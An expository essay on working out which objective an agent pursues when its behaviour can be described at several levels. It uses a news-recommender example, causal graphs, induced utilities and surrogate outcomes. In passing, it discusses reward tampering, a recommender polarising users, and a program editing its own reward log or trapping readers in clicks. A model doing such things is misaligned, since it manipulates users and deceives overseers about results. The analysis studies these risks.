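# Which objective an agent pursues when its behaviour is described at several levels of abstraction

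## Agents, utility functions and causal models

Decision theorists and AI researchers call a system an "agent" when its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of an objective, such as a shopper comparing prices, a firm setting them, or a program choosing its next move in a game. Often more than one objective fits the same behaviour, because a choice can bring about one result soon and another later, and an observer can describe either result broadly or in detail.

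Take a program that recommends articles on a news site. Each time a reader arrives, the program shows article A or article B. The reader clicks on the article or does not, and later subscribes to the site or does not. Call the recommender's decision $D$, the click $S$ and the subscription $T$. Readers click on A 60% of the time and on B 30% of the time. Of those who click, 10% go on to subscribe; of those who don't, 2% do. A subscription has a value of 100, and no subscription has a value of 0. The recommender shows A every time. Does it want clicks or subscriptions? ("Want" implies nothing here about feelings, only that supposing a goal helps an observer to predict the choices.)

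### Policies and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each value of some variable a number, and that variable is its target variable. In the recommender's case one candidate has $T$ as its target, with $U(\text{subscribe})=100$ and $U(\text{no subscription})=0$. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it:

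$$EU(d)=\sum_t P(t\mid d)\,U(t)$$

Article A leads to a subscription with probability $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.02=0.068$, so its expected utility is 6.8. For B the probability is $0.3\times0.10+0.7\times0.02=0.044$, and the expected utility is 4.4. The same arithmetic is easier to see with 10,000 readers for each article:

| Article | Readers who click | Subscribers among them | Readers who don't click | Subscribers among them | All subscribers |
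|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 600 | 4,000 | 80 | 680 |
| B | 3,000 | 300 | 7,000 | 140 | 440 |

So a recommender that maximises subscriptions shows A. But so does one that maximises clicks, since A draws twice as many.

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action given what it observes. This recommender observes nothing about the reader, so its policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of showing A. If it could see whether the reader had visited before, the policy would need one probability for new readers and another for returning ones. The expected utility in subscriptions is $4.4+2.4p$, and the expected number of clicks per reader is $0.3+0.3p$. Both increase with $p$, so the two objectives rank every possible policy in the same order, with $p=1$ the best, and no record of past choices can show which one the recommender pursues. This agreement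 is not a coincidence, because averaging the value of a subscription over what follows a click, and over what follows no click, gives an induced utility for clicks, which the next section derives.

The figure of 100 is a convention. If a subscription had a value of 200 and no subscription a value of 50, the two articles would score 60.2 and 56.6, with A still higher. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes which act scores highest, so preferences determine a utility function only up to scale and shift.

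An agent's choice under uncertainty can depend on the gaps between the utilities of the outcomes as well as on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

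When the target has only two values, there are no gaps to compare. Only three utility functions then remain, one in favour, one against and one indifferent, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes of a mouse that either gets a piece of cheese or doesn't. The recommender's steady choice of A rules out a dislike of subscriptions but not indifference to them. If both outcomes have a value of 7, then choosing A, choosing B and tossing a coin all score 7, and every policy is optimal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that under a constant utility function every variable in a model counts as an agent. This attribution makes no false predictions, but only because it rules out no behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper on recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour,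 uses the term "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The constant function is the extreme case because it makes every policy optimal.

### Causal graphs, interventions and screening off

Clicks and subscriptions aren't just two items on a list of candidates, since clicks help to produce subscriptions. A causal graph records relations of this sort. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first is a direct cause of the second. For the recommender the graph is

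$$D\rightarrow S\rightarrow T$$

and $S$, through which the decision affects the subscription, is a mediator. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the model. A modeller who added a node for opening the payment page, between $S$ and $T$, would no longer draw an arrow from the click straight to the subscription. The missing arrow from $D$ to $T$ is an assumption too, and a substantive one. It means that the choice of article affects subscriptions only by way of clicks, which would be false if B's headline alone moved some readers to subscribe without opening the article.

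Adding probabilities turns the graph into a causal Bayesian network. The probability of any full course of events is then a product with one factor per variable: $P(d,s,t)=P(d)\,P(s\mid d)\,P(t\mid s)$.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system alone. In the product, this removes that variable's factor. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the recommender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. An analyst who sees a click should raise the probability that the article was A from 1/2 to 2/3, because A gets twice as many clicks as B. Now suppose an engineer changes the page so that the article opens by itself for everyone, and that an article opened this way affects readers just as a clicked one does. The open article is no longer evidence about which article the coin picked, so the probability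 of A stays at 1/2. As with an ordinary click, 10% of readers then subscribe, which is written $P(\text{subscribe}\mid do(\text{click}))=0.10$ in standard notation.

The table above also illustrates screening off. If we don't know whether a reader clicked, the article shown helps predict whether they subscribe, since 6.8% of A's readers subscribe and only 4.4% of B's. Among readers who click, however, the rate is 10% for both articles (600 of 6,000 for A and 300 of 3,000 for B), and among those who don't, it is 2% for both. Once $S$ is known, the decision $D$ gives no further information about $T$, so $P(T\mid S,D)=P(T\mid S)$, and $S$ is said to screen off $D$ from $T$.

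A test called d-separation can often establish this from the graph alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it in terms of paths, which may run along arrows or against them. A set of variables blocks a path if one of its members is on the path as a link in a chain ($\rightarrow S\rightarrow$) or as a common cause ($\leftarrow S\rightarrow$). It also blocks a path on which two arrows collide at some variable ($\rightarrow W\leftarrow$), as long as neither $W$ nor anything downstream of $W$ belongs to the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and it then screens one off from the other whatever the probabilities are. In the recommender's graph, $S$ is a link in the only path between $D$ and $T$, so it d-separates them.

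The clause about collisions seems odd at first, but a hidden cause brings it into play. Suppose a keen interest in the news makes a reader likelier to click and also likelier to subscribe. There is now a second path from $D$ to $T$, running forwards to $S$, back up to the reader's interest and down to $T$, with a collision at $S$. Knowing that the reader clicked opens this path. Someone who clicked on B, the less attractive article, is probably keener on news than someone who clicked on A, and for that reason likelier to subscribe. The article now carries information that the click does not. (The test works in one direction only. In special cases the numbers cancel, and a variable screens off another even though the graph has an open path.)

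### Influence diagrams and instrumental goals

An influence diagram adds a goal to a causal graph by sorting the variables into three types. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes for what it optimises, and round chance nodes for everything else. Arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent can observe when it chooses. A policy specifies how the agent decides, which the diagram leaves open.

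In the recommender's diagram, $D$ becomes a square and $S$ and $T$ are circles. If the diamond is attached to $T$, the program seeks subscriptions. Moving the diamond to $S$, with the rest of the diagram unchanged, makes the program seek clicks instead.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar system with the diamond at clicks. The posts a program shows can influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The designers want the program to show posts that suit each user's interests, not to polarise users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Clicks come last in this diagram and opinions are in the middle, whereas clicks are in the middle in the subscription case. Whether an event is an end or a means thus depends on where the modeller puts the diamond.

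A terminal goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal test for instrumental goals: the agent can cause the event, and the event raises the agent's reward. If the recommender's terminal goal is subscriptions, clicks meet both conditions, because showing A rather than B raises the chance of a click from 0.3 to 0.6, and a click raises the chance of a subscription from 0.02 to 0.10. A recommender whose terminal goal is clicks does not have subscriptions as an instrumental goal, because a subscription comes after the click and does not cause it. It still wins 680 subscribers from every 10,000 readers as a side effect.

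*Agent Incentives* gives a graphical version of the test. A diagram allows for an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The incentive exists if expected utility would change were A kept on the screen while the reader clicked or not as the same reader would have done with B on the screen. For the seeker of subscriptions, expected utility drops from 6.8 to 4.4, so the incentive is real. The diagram alone could not show this, because a modeller might draw the arrow from $S$ to $T$ even if clickers and non-clickers subscribed at the same rate, and then there would be no reason to pursue clicks. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams to rule out instrumental goals, never to establish that an agent has them.

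A subscription does not cause its own value of 100, although the arrow from $T$ into the diamond utility node looks causal. Jørgensen and colleagues prefer to treat utility as a function of the variables and leave it out of the graph. They imagine two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. Two separate utility nodes would then depend on each other logically, and a causal graph does not allow that kind of dependence.

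### Mechanism variables

The click rates and subscription rates have so far been constants. To ask what the recommender would do if they were different, a modeller needs variables that represent them. A mechanism variable represents the rule that produces another variable, so the model can include changes to that rule. The mechanism of $S$ is the pair of click rates (0.6 for A, 0.3 for B), the mechanism of $T$ is the pair of subscription rates (0.10 and 0.02), and the mechanism of $D$ is the policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls the mechanisms of decisions "decision rule variables" and the others "parameter variables". It also adds arrows from other mechanisms into the decision rules, since an agent may choose its rule based on how the world works.

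*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore yields cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$, and choosing left with probability 0.3. Lowering the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1 is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse should switch to choosing left if it has enough trials to discover the change. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its habit, is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

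The recommender works the same way. Suppose the site permanently rewrites both headlines, so that A now draws 30% of readers and B 60%, and then retrains the program. A recommender that responds to consequences will switch to recommending B, whereas one with a hard-coded preference for A will not. The switch is therefore evidence that the program's choices depend on their consequences. It doesn't show which consequence matters, because a program that seeks clicks and one that seeks subscriptions would both switch.

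### Two kinds of move between descriptions

Replacing "it wants subscriptions" with "it wants clicks" moves back along a causal chain from an effect to its cause. The two descriptions concern different events at different times, and either event can occur without the other. For example, 80 of article A's 680 subscribers never clicked. Whether the replacement is safe depends on the probabilities connecting clicks to subscriptions, which are facts about readers and could be different next year.

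A move between grains is different. Suppose the site sells monthly and annual plans. A detailed variable then has three values (none, monthly, annual), and replacing it with $T$, which lumps the last two together, is a coarse-graining. An annual subscription is one kind of subscription, so it doesn't cause a subscription, and no time passes between them. No one can intervene to make $T$ "subscribed" while the detailed variable stays at "none". The test for this move is whether the lumped values are alike for the purpose at hand. An observer may also lump together the parts of an agent, as when someone speaks of what a firm wants and leaves out its staff. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simpler causal model under which matching interventions have matching effects, and it covers these cases too.

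In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that, without precise definitions of the goals, it is very hard to tell an agent directed at a goal with $n$ conditions from one directed at the same goal with one more condition. For example, a player who wins a tennis match may have wanted to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain number of minutes. They consider such definitions impractical outside toy examples. The difficulty is real when the record of behaviour is fixed. If a recommender's subscribers have all happened to choose annual plans, its behaviour fits "wants subscriptions" and "wants annual subscriptions" equally well. The problem looks more tractable if the agent can face new choices, such as one between an article that sells many monthly plans and one that sells a few annual plans.

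Everyday language does not always distinguish a later step in a causal chain from a more detailed description of the same event. In "It doesn't really want subscriptions, it wants revenue", "revenue" could mean the payments that follow a subscription and sometimes fail, which are a later step. It could also mean the price of the plan the reader picked, which describes the subscription itself in more detail.

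The two moves also interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a variable may fail to screen off others if it is too coarse. Suppose "click" covers both a glance and a full read, only full reads lead to subscriptions, and A's clicks are mostly glances. Among readers who click, the article then helps predict who will subscribe, so $S$ no longer screens off $D$ from $T$. A variable that separated glances from full reads could still screen off $D$ from $T$, so the step from subscriptions back to clicks may be sound at one grain but not at another.

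## Rewriting a goal about one variable as a goal about another

The subscription-seeker and the click-seeker rank all policies the same way because a short calculation converts a utility function over subscriptions into one over clicks with the same expected value. The calculation is valid only if, once clicks (S) are known, the agent's decision (D) gives no further information about subscriptions (T). Fairly ordinary features of a website can break that condition.

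### The induced utility

Of the readers who click, 10% subscribe, and a subscription has a value of 100. To a seeker of subscriptions a click is therefore worth $0.10\times100=10$, and the absence of a click is worth $0.02\times100=2$. These two numbers make up the induced utility over clicks. In general,

$$U_S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)$$

Article A draws a click 60% of the time, so its expected utility is $0.6\times10+0.4\times2=6.8$. Article B's is $0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$. Counting subscriptions directly gave the same two scores.

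MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agreement holds for every policy if S screens off D from T. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $P_\pi$ for the probabilities that result when the agent follows it. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
E_\pi[U_T] &= \sum_t P_\pi(t)\,U_T(t)\\
&= \sum_s P_\pi(s)\sum_t P_\pi(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)\\
&= \sum_s P_\pi(s)\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U_T(t)\\
&= \sum_s P_\pi(s)\,U_S(s)\;=\;E_\pi[U_S]
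\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of expected utility. The second groups the cases by the value of S, as one might count subscribers separately among clickers and non-clickers. The third drops the subscript $\pi$ from $P_\pi(t\mid s)$, and is the only line that needs an assumption, namely that this probability does not depend on $\pi$. The last line replaces the inner sum with the induced utility.

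To see what allows this, split the link from clicks to subscriptions by article:

$$P_\pi(t\mid s)=\sum_d P_\pi(d\mid s)\,P(t\mid s,d)$$

The policy enters through $P_\pi(d\mid s)$, the share of clicks that come from each article. If S screens off D from T, then $P(t\mid s,d)$ is the same for every article and factors out of the sum, and the remaining shares add up to one. Otherwise, a click could be worth 10 under one policy and 7 under another, so there would be no single utility function over clicks.

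The condition must hold for every policy the agent might follow, and a record of one policy may not show whether it does. If a recommender always shows A, D never varies in the record, so D adds nothing to any prediction. S then trivially screens off D from T, regardless of what would happen if the recommender showed B. If S d-separates D from T in the causal graph, the condition holds under every policy.

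The induced utility of the recommender equals 2 plus 8 for a click, which is a rescaled and shifted version of 1 for a click and 0 for none, so the plain click-seeker behaved identically. With more than two values, the relative sizes of the utilities matter too. Suppose the site distinguishes readers who ignore an article, skim it or read it to the end, and these readers subscribe with probabilities 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, giving induced utilities of 2, 6 and 10. An article that everyone skims has an expected utility of 6, and so does one that half the readers finish and the other half ignore. A program that counts opened articles prefers the first, and a program that counts finished ones prefers the second. A subscription-seeker is indifferent between them, so neither count reproduces its preferences.

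### A newspaper that used the identity

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) applied the same identity at *The Boston Globe* in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. The newspaper wanted to offer discounts to digital subscribers when doing so would raise long-term revenue, but it couldn't wait years to identify them. The researchers used historical data to estimate expected long-term revenue from a subscriber's characteristics and their payments and reading over six months. This expectation, which they call a surrogate index, is an induced utility with short-term behaviour as S and long-term revenue as T.

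They prove that, in a randomised experiment, every targeting policy has the same value on the index as on the long-term outcome if two further conditions hold. One is screening off, which they call surrogacy. The other is comparability, which requires the link between short-term behaviour and long-term outcome to be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

In the first experiment, on about 45,000 subscribers, the treated group paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The policy learned from the index did about as well as one learned later from the long-term outcomes, with no statistically detectable difference, and better than one that took short-term proxies as the goal. So the earlier variable was a good substitute when its values had the right weights, but maximising it directly worked less well. This doesn't establish that surrogacy held exactly at the *Globe*,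 since two policies can perform alike under weaker conditions.

### When the article has another route to subscriptions

Suppose B's headline is so persuasive that 8% of the readers who don't click on it subscribe anyway, and nothing else changes. B now scores $0.3\times10+0.7\times8=8.6$ and beats A's 6.8. A reader who doesn't click is worth 2 after seeing A and 8 after seeing B, so the average value of "no click" depends on how often the program shows each. An analyst who applies the formula to the recommender's records gets a different answer for each policy:

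| Policy that produced the records | Value of no click | Formula's score for A | Formula's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Fair coin | 5.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Always B | 8 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The formula puts A ahead in every row, although B wins more subscribers.

A utility function over clicks can still fit both articles. It assigns 4.4 to a click and 10.4 to no click, which gives 6.8 for A, 8.6 for B, and the right value for any mixture of the two. Taken at face value, it describes a recommender that prefers no click to a click, even though, for each article, users who click are more likely to subscribe than users who don't. Such a fit is easy to find because there are two numbers to choose and only two scores to match.

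Suppose a third article, C, has an ordinary headline and draws clicks from 45% of readers, so that its true score is $0.45\times10+0.55\times2=5.6$. Its click rate is halfway between those of A and B, so any utility over clicks must put its score halfway between theirs too, which here is 7.7. No utility over clicks can even get the ranking right, because the subscription-seeker ranks C last, while a utility over clicks either puts C in the middle or scores all three the same.

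A smaller leak can be harmless. If 4% of B's non-clickers subscribed, B would score 5.8 and the formula would still be right to recommend A. The recommendation becomes wrong only when that rate exceeds about 5.4%. Yang and colleagues make the general point that choosing the best action requires knowing the sign of each difference between actions, and an error in the size of a difference matters only if it flips the sign. The identity is therefore a stronger condition than agreement about the best action, because it makes the two objectives agree on the value of every policy, including bad ones.

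### When the agent wants clicks from some readers only

Suppose the recommender can see whether a reader is new or returning, and half of readers are of each type. Both types click on A 60% of the time and on B 30% of the time. New readers subscribe at the same rates as before, 10% after a click and 2% otherwise. Many returning readers have come to sign up and are distracted by an article, so they subscribe at 2% after a click and 10% otherwise.

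For new readers A scores 6.8 and B 4.4. For returning readers A scores $0.6\times2+0.4\times10=5.2$ and B scores $0.3\times2+0.7\times10=7.6$. The best policy shows A to new readers and B to returning ones. Compare it with two others:

| Policy | Readers who click | Expected utility in subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A to new readers, B to returning | 45% | 7.2 |
| A fair coin for everyone | 45% | 6.0 |
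| B to new readers, A to returning | 45% | 4.8 |

All three bring in the same number of clicks, so a utility over clicks must score them equally. It cannot represent an agent that wants clicks from one group and not from the other. The problem is a path in the causal graph that runs from the decision back to the reader's type, which the program observes, and from there to the subscription. The click isn't on that path, so it doesn't block it.

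Adding the reader's type to the target variable repairs the rewriting. The utility is now 10 if a new reader clicks or a returning reader doesn't, and 2 otherwise. Click and type together screen off the article from the subscription, and the expected utilities come out at 7.2, 6.0 and 4.8, as they should. A target may include variables that the agent can't influence, as the reader's type is here. MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent receives an instruction as input, an observer can fully appreciate its pursuit of a goal only if the target includes the instruction.

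It matters here that the type changes the *effect* of a click. If returning readers were instead 5 percentage points more likely to subscribe whether or not they clicked, the article would still carry extra information about subscriptions whenever the program treated the two types differently, so screening off would fail. But the extra subscriptions would come whatever the program did, adding the same amount to every policy's score, so a utility over clicks alone would be enough. Screening off is therefore sufficient for the rewriting, but not always necessary.

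The repair also requires a record of the type, and Yang and colleagues describe a case where there may be none. Perhaps only very dedicated subscribers normally read some category of content, and an intervention induces less dedicated people to read it too. Reading it then predicts less loyalty than it used to. The analyst might test for this problem by checking whether the intervention still predicts the outcome among people with the same short-term behaviour. If it does, the intervention may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the behaviour, or a hidden cause may affect both the behaviour and the outcome. The check can't distinguish between these explanations.

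### Decisions that come after the click

So far the recommender has made one choice per reader and then waited. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) notes that almost all work on surrogates has this form, with a single intervention followed by the surrogate measures and then the delayed outcome. Suppose the recommender can also act after a click, by displaying a special offer that raises the reader's chance of subscribing from 10% to 15%. A click is then worth 10 if the recommender won't show the offer and 15 if it will. The click screens off the first decision from the subscription, but it doesn't screen off the later decision about the offer.

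The usual remedy is to settle the later choice before working backwards. If the program will always make the offer, a click is worth 15. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, call the result the value of a state, meaning the reward an agent can expect from that state onward, given how it will act. This value is an induced utility that takes the agent's future actions into account.

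Using this value as a reward causes problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and its attempts to leave rarely succeed. When one does, the agent reaches the means state, where each step gives a reward of −1 and it can either stay or move on to the end state. The end state gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state.

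If the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state and receives a reward of 100 at the end, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns $100-1=99$, or about 0.97 per step. If a designer then sets the reward at the means to 5 as a modest encouragement, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the new reward therefore stays there forever and loses 1 per step under the original reward, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward has this effect when the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

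The identity doesn't cover this case, because the means is valuable only if the agent later moves on, and the agent hasn't yet decided whether to do so. On the news site, a reader clicked at most once per visit, so the program couldn't keep collecting clicks from the same visit. If a program earned 10 for every click and could keep the same reader clicking all evening, it might do well by never letting them reach the payment page.

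Designers can replace one goal with another without meaning to. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices, when applied to comparisons of single steps, learns the value of each state instead of its reward if people choose with the future in mind. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, though she may dislike the taste. An assistant trained this way would cook her more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

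### From a cause to its effect

Can the rewriting also run forwards, from a goal about clicks to a goal about subscriptions? The same formula applies, but now $U_S$ is given and $U_T$ is unknown. For a pure click-seeker, with 1 for a click and 0 for none, let $x$ be the utility of a subscription and $y$ the utility of no subscription. They have to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.10\,x+0.90\,y&=1\\
0.02\,x+0.98\,y&=0
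\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $x=12.25$ and $y=-0.25$. A recommender that maximises this utility over subscriptions has the same expected utility under every policy as one that counts clicks.

Engineers meet this system of equations when a sensor is unreliable. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, consider a program that receives a garbled version of its true reward, with known probabilities of each error. They solve for substitute rewards whose average, given the true reward, equals the true reward. If a click plays the part of the true reward and a subscription the part of the garbled signal, their formula gives 12.25 and $-0.25$. (Wang and colleagues wrote about noisy rewards, not websites. The application to clicks, and the example with reading lengths below, are original illustrations that come from no paper.)

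The two subscription rates differ by only 0.08, so the two utilities have to differ by $1/0.08=12.5$ to make a click worth 1. As the rates moved closer together, the required gap in utility would grow without limit. If they were equal, there would be no solution, because subscriptions would give no information about clicks. A program that learned from this signal would also need more data. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the difference in rates, here a factor of about 156. The required gap is also larger for outcomes further down the chain. If 70% of subscribers renew and nobody else can, clickers renew at 7% and non-clickers at 1.4%, so rewriting a click-seeker as a renewal-seeker requires a gap of about 17.9.

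With three reading lengths a solution may not exist at all. Take the subscription chances 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10 again, and an agent that wants readers to skim, with utilities 0, 1 and 0. The requirements are

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.02\,x+0.98\,y&=0\\
0.06\,x+0.94\,y&=1\\
0.10\,x+0.90\,y&=0
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the first line from the third gives $x=y$, and then both must be 0, which contradicts the second line. For any utility over subscriptions, expected utility is linear in the chance of subscribing, so the middle reading length, whose chance is halfway between the other two, must get a utility halfway between theirs. No utility over subscriptions can therefore represent a preference for skimming above all else.

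Such an agent can still be mistaken for a subscription-seeker for a while. If the only articles available are one that everyone skims and one that everyone ignores, both agents show the first. Their choices differ once an article that everyone finishes is available.

When the effect has more values than the cause, the problem is that there are too many solutions. If the site distinguishes between no subscription, a monthly one and an annual one, three utilities have to satisfy only two equations, one for a click and one for no click. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define a related transformation for rewards that depend on a state, an action and the next state. It can raise the reward for one possible next state and lower it for another, provided the average reward for each state and action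 stays the same. If 10% of clicks lead to a subscription, adding 9 to the reward for a subscription after a click and subtracting 1 from the reward for no subscription after a click leaves the average unchanged, since $0.1\times9-0.9\times1=0$. The equivalence depends on the transition probabilities, so two rewards that are equivalent at a 10% subscription rate need not be equivalent at 20%.

### Instrumental goals that look terminal

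If an agent that seeks subscriptions values clicks at 10 and non-clicks at 2 under every policy, its choice of policy doesn't distinguish it from an agent that values clicks for their own sake with those numbers. MacDermott and colleagues call such an instrumental goal a pseudo-terminal goal. They prove that if a mediator screens off a decision from its target, the decision scores at least as high on their measure of goal-directedness towards the mediator as towards the target.

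A means to an agent's goal looks like an end only if its value to that goal is the same in all circumstances. In the example with new and returning readers, the recommender has reason to seek clicks from new readers, but an observer who looked only at total clicks might not see it pursuing clicks, because the total is 45% under both the best policy and the worst.

MacDermott and colleagues infer that an agent directed at next week must also be directed at tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait for next week's result. This is right if "tomorrow" means everything about tomorrow through which today's decisions can affect next week. But a single fact about tomorrow, such as whether a report is finished, will seldom capture every way today's work affects next week's outcome. If the agent goes on making decisions during the week, the value of tomorrow's state also depends on those later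 decisions. The two goals are also indistinguishable only while the link from tomorrow to next week stays fixed, and an experimenter can change that link.

### Places for a utility along the chain

Clicks and subscriptions are both events in the world outside the program, but an objective can also concern the program's inputs, memory or outputs. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the internal structure of agents, assumes a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment and distinguishes four places where a utility function can go:

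| Target | In the recommender's case | An example from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The reader subscribes | A paperclip maximiser |
| Observation | The site's log reports a subscription | A video game agent that values the sight of its score |
| Internal state | The program's stored tally goes up | A bot that cares only about being happy |
| Action | The program shows article A | A bot that just wants to twitch |

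A goal can combine variables. The essay's example is a utilitarian who also follows moral rules about what one may do, so their utility function covers both the environment and actions.

A subscription causes a log entry, so rewriting a goal about subscriptions as a goal about the log replaces a cause with its effect. If the log is accurate, the two goals are interchangeable. If the log misses 5% of subscriptions and falsely records one for 1% of non-subscribers, the linear system still has a solution, about 105.3 for a logged subscription and $-1.1$ for no logged subscription. But if the program can write to the log, its decisions can change the log without changing whether anyone subscribes. The error rates then depend on the policy, and the rewriting fails for the same reason as it did with the persuasive headline.

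An earlier essay, *Locality of goals*, orders objectives by how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved them. "My sensor reads 23" is very local, "the room is at 23 °C" is less so, and "nobody in the world dies of cancer" is hardly local at all. The essay draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of the thermostat. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other devices, so it is hard to argue that its goal is about heat. Dennett argues that as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer such substitutions work, and its goals can be interpreted more specifically.

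An agent's goal can be about any of several successive variables in the environment. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* gives an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which someone choosing a chess move might have preferences about the move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about the respect that a win would earn their research team, or about living a fulfilling life. A goal about a later variable in this list can't always be rewritten exactly as a goal about an earlier one. For example, keeping the bishop doesn't screen off the move from the result, because a player can keep the bishop and still leave the king exposed. The full board position does screen off the move, provided that how both sides will play from there is fixed.

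*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places the possible motivations of a trained AI on a causal graph. In its example, a coding program earns a reward equal to the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Reward in training increases the program's influence once the developer deploys it, and that influence can have long-run effects on the world. A program may earn high reward in training whether it seeks reward, influence or some distant effect of influence.

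A program that seeks only to pass tests falls short, because the tests don't screen off its code from the reward. The code also affects the reward through the other model's score. A utility function that adds the test results and that score accounts for both routes. The essay also considers a program that wants a high reward figure in the log files. Training will favour this program too, as long as passing tests is the best way to get that figure. If the program can edit the log files without affecting the reward used in training, training won't favour it for doing so.

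A goal about a later variable in the chain can always be rewritten as a goal about the action that starts it. Assigning each article its expected utility in subscriptions, 6.8 for A and 4.4 for B, gives a utility function over actions with the same expected value as the original under every policy. If the agent observes something before acting, the utility function must be over the observation and the action together. No screening-off condition can fail, because nothing comes between the action and itself.

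The result is uninformative for the same reason. If whatever a system does scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any system with a fixed response to each situation is a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little insight in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. Moving forwards from actions is a real test because it can fail. With ordinary headlines, article C scores 5.6, between A and B. Neither a liking nor a dislike for subscriptions can explain a recommender that always shows C, since a liking would select A and a dislike would select B.

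A reader's comment on *Locality of goals* adds that a distant goal gives an agent reason to care about only part of what is nearby. If distant events depend on a nearby variable only through some summary of it, then a goal about those events is a goal about the summary. The induced utility likewise depends only on the summary. If readers who click on a phone and readers who click on a laptop subscribe at the same rate, both kinds of click have an induced utility of 10, so an agent that wants subscriptions has no reason to distinguish between them.

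## Coarser and finer descriptions of the same outcomes

Coarse-graining outcomes means treating different outcomes as the same, such as clicks on phones and clicks on laptops. Every statement of an objective does this to some extent, because no one can list everything about an outcome that might matter to an agent. For example, "It wants subscriptions" leaves out the plan, the price and how soon the reader will cancel. Whether an observer can safely leave out such details depends on what the agent values and which actions it can take.

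### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage built his decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) from states and outcomes. States are features of the world that the agent can't control and may be unsure about, and outcomes are what matters to the agent. An act assigns an outcome to each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a stroll without an umbrella gives a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts obey six axioms, the person ranks acts by expected utility, calculated from a single probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes.

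Any list of states and outcomes that a person can write down leaves something out. Savage called such a list a small world, as opposed to the grand world, whose description omits nothing. His example is a man named Jones who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure outcomes. But Jones will enjoy the convertible much more if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. In a more detailed description, "has the convertible" is therefore an act with uncertain results. A consequence in the small world is an act in the larger one, and its utility is the expected utility of that act.

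Suppose the convertible is worth 90 to Jones with the holiday and 40 without it, and the sedan is worth 60 either way. If the chance of the holiday is 0.3, owning the convertible has a utility of $0.3\times90+0.7\times40=55$, and Jones buys the sedan. If the chance rises to 0.5, the convertible's utility is 65 and he buys it instead. An observer who uses the three coarse outcomes would report that Jones's tastes have changed, although only his expectations about the holiday have changed.

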